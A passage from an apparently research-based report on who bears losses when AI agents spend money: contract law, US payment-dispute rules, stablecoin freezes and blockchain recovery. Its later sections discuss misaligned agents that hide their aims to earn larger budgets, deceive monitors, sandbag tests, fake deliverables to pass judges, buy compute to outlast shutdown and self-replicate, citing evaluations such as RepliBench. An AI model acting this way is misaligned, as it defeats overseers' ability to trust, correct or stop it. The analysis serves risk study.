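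Most of the controversy concerns liability. The member would not normally owe the AIC's debts. Nor would it be liable for what the AIC did as the member's instrument or agent, if the AIC had enough capital at the time. These protections would not cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that an AIC would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protections are too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

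Suing an AI entity for damages is useful only if the entity has money. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. An owner could split a business with $1 million among ten companies with $100,000 each, and someone harmed by one of them could then recover at most $100,000. If all ten used the same AI model, one defect could also cause all of them to do harm at once. Zucca therefore thinks the incentives of the model's developer matter most, although current law makes developers pay for only a small share of the harm.

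Delaware's draft may protect owners less than either side assumes. The member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the state sets the minimum at $100,000, and an AIC with $250,000 in cash and no other debts loses a lawsuit for $1 million. To be adequately capitalised again, it would need assets of more than $1.1 million, so the member would have to contribute over $850,000. But under another clause, the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which clause takes precedence.

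Some writers would let AI systems own assets directly. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that an agent with its own goals would need money or computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting AI almost any rights, including by allowing companies run only by machines, would lead step by step to human disempowerment, and that the law should require human control of AI systems. The threat of losing assets can deter an agent only if a court is able to take them. A court could order a bank to hand over an agent's balance, but it could not seize cryptocurrency whose key exists only inside a sealed machine.

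### Contracts made by software

An agent doesn't need to be a legal person to make a contract for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two of these programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions or read the terms. According to the official comments, a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

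The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If an agent signs up for a $1,200 subscription that its user told it to find, the user can't escape the contract by saying they never saw the terms.

The law is less clear when the agent disobeys its instructions. A company is often bound by a purchase that exceeds an employee's private instructions if the company led the seller to think the employee had authority, but not if the seller knew about the limit. Courts could apply this rule to software. A shop that had received a signed mandate for a coffee grinder would then struggle to enforce the sale of an espresso machine. But Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues note in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that mandates remain untested in court.

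The Act also lets a person cancel some mistaken transactions, for example if they typed 100 instead of 10 and the shop's software gave them no chance to correct it. The rule doesn't help someone whose own agent entered the wrong number, because it covers only errors that an individual makes when dealing with another party's software.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency exchange had no right to reverse trades made after a fault on its platform. Orders from two trading programs had led to sales of ether at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the seller's programmer knew when writing the software. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to an AI agent that chooses its own strategy, because the agent's developer may never have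 considered anything like the trade in question.

### Who pays for the wrong holiday?

In Wagman's example of a family holiday, the agent stayed within its $5,000 budget but booked flights for the wrong weekend, chose a hotel far from the beach and let the airline's agent remove the checked bags from the booking. Wagman gives no prices, but if the useless flights cost $1,800, taxis to the beach $240 and bags at the airport $160, the family has lost $2,200.

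Wagman names five parties who might bear a loss like this:

| Party | Reason to make it pay | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gave an unclear instruction | The dates were clear |
| AI provider | Its model misread the instruction | The user could have added conditions |
| Merchant | Its agent obtained worse terms for the family | It delivered exactly what the family's agent ordered |
| Platform | Ranked the distant hotel too highly | The listing showed the location |
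| Payment company | Carried out the payments | Every payment was authorised |

There is currently no rule for choosing among them. In practice the family is likely to bear the loss unless someone agrees to a refund, because the contracts are probably valid and the sellers did what they agreed to do. Rights to dispute a payment may help in some cases, but they mostly cover payments that nobody authorised or goods that never arrived.

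Ohio's bill would also leave it unclear whether the family or the provider is responsible. It makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm. The family seems to fit that description, but the provider could too, because the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who creates, deploys or operates an AI system. A developer would be liable as a developer only if a defect caused the harm.

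Wagman proposes settling the question in advance, for example by asking who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. The answer depends on the mistake. For the flights, the provider could make its agent confirm the dates before buying anything nonrefundable. If one trip in 200 has the wrong dates and each mistake costs $1,800, the average loss is $9 a trip. Confirming the dates might take ten seconds of the user's time, which costs about 8 cents at $30 an hour. The provider should therefore pay if its agent never asked, and the user should pay if they confirmed the wrong weekend.

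The airline could have prevented the loss on the bags more easily than anyone else, by stating plainly that the new fare excluded them. The hotel case is less clear. The family could have set a maximum distance from the beach, but an agent planning a beach holiday should probably have asked for one.

The card industry used a similar rule when it introduced chip cards. Whichever party had not adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman adds that clear rules would let companies price and insure the risk. But checking whether a shop has a chip reader is easier than judging whether an agent interpreted "a relaxing weekend" reasonably. The rule would work best for simple safeguards, such as confirming dates, and many disputes about judgement would remain.

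Wagman also points to product liability, which allocates losses from defects among the companies in a supply chain. It is a weaker model for a ruined holiday, because US product liability law generally covers injuries and damage to other property, but not purely financial losses. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product, but they have a similar limit.

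Licensing law could lead a payment provider to give up the power to stop a bad purchase, even if it could do so more cheaply than anyone else. Klungness and colleagues explain that a company with meaningful control over customers' payments may need a money transmission licence in each US state where it operates. A provider that can pause a suspicious payment is more likely to need these licences than one that only passes on the user's instructions.

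The companies now writing the standards for agent payments are unlikely to settle the question of liability by themselves. Wagman argues that private standards work well for identity and payment, where everyone gains from compatible systems, but badly for liability, because each company would prefer someone else to take the loss. A legislature or regulator would probably have to set at least the default rule.

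Wagman's last proposal is a duty of loyalty, modelled on the rules that require financial brokers and advisers to disclose conflicts and act in a client's best interest. If the distant hotel paid the agent's provider a $150 commission and a hotel on the beach paid nothing, the family couldn't tell whether the agent chose the distant hotel by mistake or because of the commission. The duty would require the provider to disclose the commission and let someone independent check the choice. It would not address errors that involve no conflict of interest, such as booking the flights for the wrong weekend.

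## Which grants can be taken back

A principal can usually revoke an agent's spending authority quickly by deleting an API key, cancelling a payment token or revoking a session key. Even if someone else is legally responsible for a loss, getting the money back (clawback) normally requires help from a seller, a bank, a stablecoin issuer or a court, and each of them needs a reason to act.

The table shows what a principal in the US can expect. It assumes the agent has already spent the money, except in the rows for credits and gifts.

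| Grant | Who can act | How fast | On what ground | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI credits | Principal or provider | Minutes | Any | The unused credits |
| Card payment | Seller or card issuer | Up to 90 days after a dispute | No authority, or goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The full price, if the dispute succeeds |
| Bank transfer | The sending and receiving banks | Days to weeks | Error, fraud or the receiving bank's consent | Whatever the receiving bank returns |
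| Stablecoins | Issuer, then usually a court | Minutes to months | Crime, sanctions or a court order | Frozen tokens, which may never reach the payer |
| Bitcoin and similar assets | Recipient, exchange or court | Days to years | Goodwill or a legal order | Coins that someone can find and control |
| Memecoins | As for bitcoin, and sometimes the token's creator | Days to years | As for bitcoin | Tokens that may sell for far less than their quoted value |
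| Goods and services already bought | Seller | The seller's return period | The seller's terms or a breach of contract | A refund or resale value; nothing for services already used |
| Gifts from outsiders | Whoever controls the wallet | Minutes | Control of the key | The whole gift, unless someone else has a claim to it |

Unused credits are the easiest to take back. A principal can't recover computing the agent has already used, and can't count on the provider to forgive part of the bill, although AWS did this for the DN42 operator. The principal can often return physical goods, but usually not a nonrefundable flight or a report the agent has already downloaded.

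### When the customer gave the agent access

Two US federal rules cover most consumer payment disputes. Regulation E applies to electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official comments. The rules protect customers well against thieves, but much less against people they trusted.

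Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access. If a consumer lends a co-worker a debit card to buy a $20 lunch and the co-worker spends $300, the consumer is liable for all of it. The consumer remains liable for the co-worker's transfers until they tell the bank that the co-worker may no longer make them.

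The exception applies to a "person", which the rule defines as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could still treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case the customer made the payment. Or it could treat the company that operates the agent as the person who received access, so that the exception applies. Under either reading, the customer would probably pay for the agent's mistake.

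*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, treats it as largely settled that, between customer and bank, customers who give their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for what follows. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a report from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, treats the question as open. Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Goodwin's view seems more likely to prevail for honest mistakes, since neither reading of "person" helps the customer much.

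According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if a third party makes it with login details obtained by theft or fraud. A customer therefore has a strong claim if a thief copies the agent's banking password and uses it. The claim is weaker if a malicious web page causes the agent to pay the thief, because the thief never had the password and the agent had permission to use it.

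Customers can limit their liability by telling the bank as soon as they stop trusting an agent. Suppose an agent makes an unwanted $400 transfer on Monday. On Tuesday the customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, but on Wednesday the agent makes another one for $300. The customer probably bears the $400 loss but has a good claim to a refund of the $300. Telling only the company that runs the agent may not limit the customer's liability in the same way.

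The Consumer Bankers Association says a customer can lose at most $50 to a transfer that counts as unauthorised if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it within 60 days. After 60 days there is no cap. Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* that the bank has to prove the customer authorised the transfer. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments, but generally has to credit the customer's account in the meantime.

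Companies have less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Goodwin explains that a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. So if a company's agent can pass these checks and makes a $50,000 mistake, the company will generally bear the loss.

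### Disputing a credit card purchase

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, the cardholder owes nothing if a thief used only the card number to order something online. But the rule has the same exception as Regulation E for a family member or co-worker who exceeds their permission, and the exception probably covers an agent too.

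Customers can also dispute credit card purchases they did authorise. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers goods or services that the customer did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Its examples include the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. It excludes complaints about the quality of goods the customer has accepted.

The customer has to send the card issuer a written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. Until then, the customer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report it as overdue. For this kind of dispute, the customer doesn't have to complain to the seller first.

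These rules help more with a seller's mistakes than with an agent's. A customer has a good case if a shop sends an espresso machine when the agent ordered a coffee grinder, but a weaker one if the agent ordered the espresso machine by mistake, because the shop delivered what it agreed to.

The rule also lets a "designee" accept goods for the customer. If an agent downloaded a $200 dataset that the customer never wanted, the issuer might argue that the agent had accepted it as the customer's designee.

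Goodwin describes a less clear case, in which an agent books a flight within the user's instructions but leaves only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user could argue that the agent was implicitly authorized to buy only a usable ticket. Goodwin also expects some customers who merely regret a purchase to claim a delivery problem. If they succeed, the seller usually bears the loss, not the card issuer.

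Regulation Z also lets customers who have tried to settle a claim with a seller raise it with the card issuer. The purchase must normally exceed $50 and take place in the customer's state or within 100 miles of their address. Where an online purchase takes place depends on state law. Customers can claim no more than they still owe for the purchase, so it helps to complain before paying the bill.

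Card networks can offer more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks have removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments. According to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, American Express has gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases by AI agents registered on its network. That could fill the largest gap in the federal rules, depending on what American Express counts as an error.

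### Recalling a bank transfer

Most ordinary US bank transfers, such as wages and bill payments, go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that processes payments in batches. The sender can try to reverse a payment within five banking days of settlement, but only for specific errors, such as a duplicate payment. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a guide from the organisation that writes the network's rules, states that the receiving bank has no obligation to process the reversal. The bank can also refuse if the recipient's account no longer has enough money.

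The sender's bank can instead ask for the money back for any reason. Since April 2025, a rule in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) has required the receiving bank to answer within 10 banking days, but it can refuse. If an agent sends $2,000 to the wrong supplier, the principal should immediately ask its bank to request the money back, and should also contact the supplier directly.

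Regulation E's protections don't cover wire transfers, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, so a customer who wants the money back depends mainly on the two banks cooperating.

Instant transfers are even harder to undo. ACH payments have traditionally taken one to three business days, which gives a bank some chance to catch a mistake before the recipient can spend the money. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) describes two US services, FedNow and RTP, that settle payments instantly at any hour. Both make payments irrevocable and allow transfers of up to $10 million. If an agent sends $2,000 at 3 a.m., the recipient may have moved the money before the principal notices.

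A customer can sometimes get a refund for a payment that nobody can reverse. If a thief uses stolen login details to send $2,000 through FedNow, the customer's bank has no right to pull the payment back. Regulation E can still require the bank to refund the customer from its own money, less $50 if the customer reported the theft promptly. If the customer's AI agent sent the $2,000 by mistake, the customer probably can't get the payment reversed or refunded.

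### How Circle and Tether freeze tokens

The smart contracts behind Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, another large dollar stablecoin, each contain a list of blocked addresses. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the contract rejects any transfer from that address.

Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else. According to *$1.26 Billion Frozen*, by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, Tether can freeze an address without a court order but typically needs one to destroy and reissue the tokens. That order comes through civil forfeiture, a procedure for taking property linked to crime. The new tokens go to a government-controlled wallet, and victims may then have to claim their share.

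According to Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*, Tether froze $1.26 billion in USDT in 2025 and later destroyed $698 million of it, or about 56%. Destroying tokens is only a step towards repayment, so victims may have got back a much smaller share.

*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) adds up the balances held when each freeze took effect and finds $1.41 billion in Tether's USDT and $108 million in Circle's USDC. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by the cryptocurrency tracing firm AMLBot, gives a similar figure for Circle but puts Tether's total at $3.29 billion for those three years. The two counts may cover different blockchains, and AMLBot's includes Tron, where most of Tether's freezes now happen.

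The number of freezes is growing quickly. Bitquery counted 1,980 by Tether in 2024, 4,166 in 2025 and 3,061 in 2026 up to 12 August. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses, according to *Tether Freezes $344 Million in USDT* (Miller, 2026).

According to AMLBot, Tether freezes tokens proactively, working with police and tracing firms, while Circle does so only in response to court orders and official sanctions. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, requires American issuers to be able to freeze tokens when a court lawfully orders it. Neither company has much reason to freeze a seller's tokens when an agent buys the wrong product.

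*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) provides the best scholarly estimate of how quickly emergency responses contain attacks on blockchain systems. The median was about 30 minutes when a fixed group of key holders could act, as with a stablecoin issuer. But most of these cases were large attacks that specialists were already working on, so someone reporting a $2,000 theft should expect to wait longer.

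Delays matter because the recipient can move the money before the freeze. Bitquery found that the longer Tether takes to freeze an address after it first receives funds, the less money it catches. BlockSec calculated that, between November 2017 and February 2026, targets moved about $215.5 million out of their wallets before Tether's freezes took effect. Circle has also faced criticism for acting too slowly. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* describes a theft from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, in which more than $280 million in USDC moved over about six hours. Another report put the amount at $230 million.

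Freezes can also affect people who did nothing wrong. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* describes a freeze that Circle made because of a sealed civil lawsuit. One of the blocked addresses was a smart contract that moved tokens between blockchains, and AMLBot concludes that nobody appears to have checked it manually. A principal could lose access to an agent's balance in the same way. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) notes that holding the private key doesn't prevent this, because the issuer still controls the token.

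### Can anyone undo a blockchain transfer?

Marino and Juels argue that people can't reverse blockchain transactions, and that this makes harm by AI agents harder to repair. They are right that nobody can simply cancel an ordinary bitcoin payment. Bitcoin has no issuer that can block addresses, and the computers that maintain the ledger will not remove a valid transfer because the sender asks them to.

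A victim can recover money without reversing the original transfer. Investigators can use the public ledger to help trace the coins to an exchange. If that exchange holds its customers' keys, it can suspend the account, and a court can order it to hand over the balance. Coinbase's terms, for example, let it suspend accounts and stop customers from sending assets. Exchanges that check their customers' identities can also tell investigators who owns an account.

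Courts can also authorise the seizure of coins held outside an exchange if investigators obtain the private key. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid criminals about 75 bitcoin after an attack on its computers. The Justice Department traced the payment, obtained a private key and, a month later, seized 63.7 bitcoin, about 85% of the ransom. Without the key, investigators may be unable to move coins they have located.

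Some blockchains can freeze funds themselves. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks, which found that 16 had active freezing functions and another 19 could add one with fairly small changes. In May 2025, the operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million stolen from Cetus, a trading service, and its participants then voted to recover it. Gnosis, another blockchain, took about 30 days to recover $9.4 million by changing its software in December 2025. Ethereum did something similar in 2016, after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO.

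These cases disprove the strongest version of the claim, but they give someone whose agent loses $2,000 little reason to expect the money back. Elem and Talmon found that an emergency response took place in 130 of the 601 attacks where one was technically possible, or about 22%. Responses by a fixed group of key holders, the quickest type, had a containment success rate of 38% in their smaller, verified sample. The average USDT freeze in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* caught about $709,000, and police and issuers have good reasons to pursue sums like that first.

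To recover a payment, someone must also establish that a crime occurred or win a court order. If an agent sends $1,000 in bitcoin to an honest seller for a poor product, tracing the coins doesn't help, because the principal already knows who has them. The principal has to persuade the seller to refund the money, or sue. It is sensible to treat a blockchain transfer as final when the payment is small and the principal merely regrets it.

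Some tokens let their creators freeze an address, as the issuer of the cryptocurrency WLFI did to one holding $107 million that belonged to the investor Justin Sun. But even if the principal gets memecoins back, their price may have collapsed in the meantime.

### Estimating what will come back

A principal can estimate how much of a grant is recoverable with a simple formula:

expected recovery = unspent balance still under control + sum of (each amount spent × its chance of return)

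Suppose a principal grants an agent $10,000, and the agent spends $6,000 before the principal stops it. The recovery chances below are illustrative assumptions, not measured rates.

| Part of the grant | Amount | Assumed chance of return | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspent and under control | $4,000 | 100% | $4,000 |
| Card payments | $3,000 | 60% | $1,800 |
| Stablecoins sent | $2,000 | 20% | $400 |
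| Bitcoin sent | $1,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $10,000 | | $6,200 |

The $6,200 is an average over many similar cases. If the card payments were a single purchase and the stablecoins a single transfer, each would come back entirely or not at all, so the principal would recover $4,000, $6,000, $7,000 or $9,000. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of recovering only the unspent $4,000 is 40% × 80% = 32%. A business that needs at least $6,000 back to pay its bills would therefore have a 32% chance of falling short, even though the average is above $6,000.

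The chance of recovering the money depends heavily on what went wrong. If a thief stole the card number and made the card payments, the chance of a refund might be 95%, which would raise the expected recovery to $7,250. If the agent chose badly but the sellers delivered what it ordered, 10% for the card payments and zero for the stablecoins might be more realistic, which would make the expected recovery only $4,300.

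Stopping an agent early is usually worth more than pursuing the money later. If the principal had revoked the agent's access just before it sent the $2,000 in stablecoins, the expected recovery would have been $1,600 higher. Pursuing them afterwards is worth $400 on average, so paying a lawyer $1,000 to try makes no sense.

The formula also assumes that the unspent balance is safe. If a thief may have copied the key to the wallet holding the $4,000, the principal should multiply that amount by the chance of moving it before the thief does. At 50%, the expected recovery falls from $6,200 to $4,200.

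### How a grant escapes

A principal can lose control of an agent's money if the agent spends it irreversibly, if someone else has a copy of the key, or if the money came from outsiders and the principal never had a claim to it. Each problem needs a different precaution.

The only precaution against irreversible payments is to limit them beforehand, with a small balance or a cap the agent can't change. Putting money into a sealed wallet that only the agent can use is an irreversible payment, even if the agent never spends it.

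Switching off the agent doesn't stop someone else who has a copy of the key, because the key works without the agent. The principal can prepare a new address in advance and practise moving the balance there, which could save an hour in an emergency.

Gifts are different because the principal never granted them and may have no legal right to keep them. Whether the principal can stop the agent from spending them depends on who controls the wallet. If Truth Terminal had been the only holder of its wallet's key, Ayrey would have had no more power over the donated tokens than the donors did.

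Money from outsiders can also let an agent exceed its budget. Suppose a principal gives an agent $200 in a wallet whose key both of them can use, and admirers send another $5,000 to the wallet. The agent can spend $5,200 unless the wallet has its own spending limit. If the principal takes back only the original $200, the agent still has $5,000. To stop the agent from spending, the principal has to move the gifts too or block the agent from using the wallet.

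## What a misaligned agent could do with money

An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims that its principal would reject. Most of the losses described so far came from agents that misjudged a task, or from people who tricked or robbed them. A misaligned agent could handle money competently and still do harm, because it would be buying things for its own purposes. The argument for worrying about this has four steps:

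1. An agent does useful work, and its principal comes to trust it.
2. The principal raises the agent's spending limits.
3. The agent uses some of the money to buy computing power, services and human help for its own aims.
4. Some of what it bought keeps working after the principal ends the grant.

Much of what a misaligned agent could do with money is already ordinary business. OpenAI expects its users to approve fewer purchases individually as agents improve, cloud customers let agents rent servers, and the agent Luna hired staff for a shop. Purchases can also outlast the agent's authority to spend. If an agent pays a year in advance for a server that its principal doesn't know about, cancelling the agent's card won't switch the server off.

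The conjecture is that an agent would have a lasting aim of its own, hide it while handling small sums, and act on it later. None of the best-known incidents fit this pattern. Alibaba's cryptocurrency-mining agent came closest, but there is no evidence that it had a purpose for the coins.

Marino and Juels give two reasons why an agent might seek money. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent that picked up an unwanted goal in training would probably find a use for it. Money is also a shortcut to many goals that principals assign. For example, an agent told to raise a shop's ratings could buy fake reviews. This second problem is more likely in the near future because it doesn't require the agent to have a secret aim.

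### Why a clean record proves little

An honest agent would earn higher spending limits in the same way, so a principal can't treat a growing budget as a warning sign or good conduct as proof of honesty.

Suppose a principal thinks an agent is 90% likely to be honest, 5% likely to be misaligned and careless, and 5% likely to be misaligned and patient. A careless agent makes a noticeably bad purchase 2% of the time, while a patient one behaves perfectly until a large sum is within reach. The agent then makes 100 good purchases. An honest or patient agent would certainly have done this, but a careless one would have had only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰).

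| Type of agent | Probability before | Probability after 100 good purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 94.1% |
| Misaligned and careless | 5% | 0.7% |
| Misaligned and patient | 5% | 5.2% |

The purchase record makes carelessness very unlikely, but it makes a patient agent slightly more likely than before. If the principal raises the limit from $100 to $100,000, and a patient agent would take all of it, the expected loss rises from about $5 to about $5,200. Someone who initially put the chance of a patient agent at 0.01% would expect to lose only about $10. Disagreements about this argument are mostly about that initial estimate, and purchase records can't show which estimate is right.

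Models can do some of what a patient agent would need to do, but there is much less evidence that they would keep it up for months to get a bigger budget. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems escaping control, cites research in which models deceived their overseers when they believed monitoring was off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that can deliberately underperform on a test when told to, subtly enough to fool automated monitors. At the time of that report, the institute had not caught any model doing this on its own initiative.

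*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a financial system in which a blockchain records how well each agent has performed. An agent with no assets could offer its reputation as collateral for a loan, and would lose that reputation if it defaulted. This would deter an agent that expected to keep trading, but not one that planned to default once. For example, a reputation worth $2,000 in future profit is poor security for a $50,000 loan.

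### What agents can earn

Researchers have measured agents' ability to do paid work in more detail than any other part of the argument. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI counts 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

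The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise probably came from a better setup for the agents. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. It found that the second agent enabled the first to do better work with a larger budget. This is modest evidence for a claim in *Signals in the Noise* that more resources make an agent more capable, which helps it get still more resources.

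One result from these tests also shows how an agent could earn undeserved trust. GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. A principal who relies on AI to check an agent's work could raise the agent's spending limits too soon.

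A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that an agent could run a freelance business. The index supplies the client, the brief and the files, but a freelancer has to find and keep customers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on tests like this would not imply that whole professions can be automated, because the tasks are too self-contained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In Andon Labs' recent trial, where agents had to find their own customers, all 15 businesses lost money.

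### The price of independence

An agent that wanted to survive without its principal would have to pay for its own computing. The time its money lasts is:

months = funds ÷ (number of processors × hourly price × 730 hours)

Renting eight AI processors at an illustrative $2.50 an hour each costs 8 × $2.50 × 730 hours = $14,600 a month. Rental prices depend on the chip and the contract, and a larger model needs more processors, so the table also shows costs for higher prices and larger numbers of processors.

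| Funds | 8 processors at $2.50 | 8 processors at $5 | 64 processors at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 13 days |
| $1 million | 68 months | 34 months | 8.6 months |

Andreessen's $50,000 grant to Truth Terminal would have paid for eight processors for just over three months. To run for longer, an agent would need an income.

An agent could in principle cover $14,600 a month through freelance work. Projects in the Remote Labor Index are worth about $583 on average, so it would need about 25 accepted projects a month. That would take about 1,000 attempts at a 2.5% success rate, or about 61 at 41.3%. If the agent could get only typical $200 projects, it would need about 177 attempts a month at the higher rate.

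These figures are too favorable to the agent because they leave out the cost of finding clients and the damage to its reputation from delivering bad work more than half the time. Prices would also fall if thousands of agents offered the same services. But one year of improvement has reduced the workload from an unrealistic level to one that a few copies of an agent could handle, even if each project took a full day.

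Xu imagines agents routinely buying their own computing power. Owners of processors would list them on a blockchain, and agents would bid for time on them and pay with cryptocurrency they had earned. This is only a design, and the x402 payment records contain little evidence of agents supporting themselves. A misaligned agent could also use such a system, since its purpose is to let agents buy computing power without a human customer.

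### Why money is not enough

An agent cannot rent processors and run Fable 5.2, the model that scored 41.3%, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. The company can therefore cut off any agent that depends on the model, however much money the agent has, and a government can force it to do so. The US government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and made Anthropic withdraw the model three days after its release, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

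Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one can move to any computer powerful enough to run it. The AI Security Institute points out that the model's developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that other people run, and that those people can disable any additional monitoring. Because other people run these copies, the developer also can't switch off a misaligned one.

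An agent built on a company's model could use its money to rent processors for an open-weight model instead, but that different model might not share its aims. The original could leave instructions, though it is uncertain whether the new model would follow them faithfully. To survive as itself, the original would need its own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that an advanced system would have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than smaller models do.

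An agent using an open-weight model that scored 10% on the Remote Labor Index would need to attempt about 250 projects a month to pay for the eight processors, four times as many as an agent whose model scored 41.3%. It would be harder to shut down but less capable of earning enough to cover its costs. This gap in earning ability is a protection, but it shrinks whenever someone releases a better open-weight model.

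### Tests of self-replication

An agent that can copy itself to new computers is harder to stop, because its operator has to find every copy. Evaluators have studied this since at least 2023, when their tests included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, according to Marino and Juels. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed how "rogue" agents might spread by earning or stealing money and renting processors, and found no decisive barrier. The analysis was a forecast about future systems, made before agents could do most of the tasks involved.

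The AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) has 20 evaluations that test whether an AI agent can obtain a model's weights, obtain computing power, copy the model onto it and keep it running. Tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. On a set of 11 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

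The models were best at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle. The tasks were simplified, and an agent in the real world would have to complete several in a row without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to 75%, but only if nobody responded to the failures, so detection matters more than a low success rate on any one attempt.

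The summer 2025 scores are now old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, reports that models broke into other computers and copied themselves there, and says that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-spreading agents. *Signals in the Noise*, published a month later, still says current agents cannot replicate fully autonomously with public techniques, but bases this on the institute's 2025 work.

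The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model would try to replicate unprompted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to measuring this. An agent has to keep an AI service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down to reclaim resources, and the evaluators check whether the agent responds by copying itself. An agent that did so might simply be doing its assigned job too zealously, so the test can reveal dangerous behaviour without showing that the agent has a hidden aim.

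### Marino and Juels on cryptocurrency

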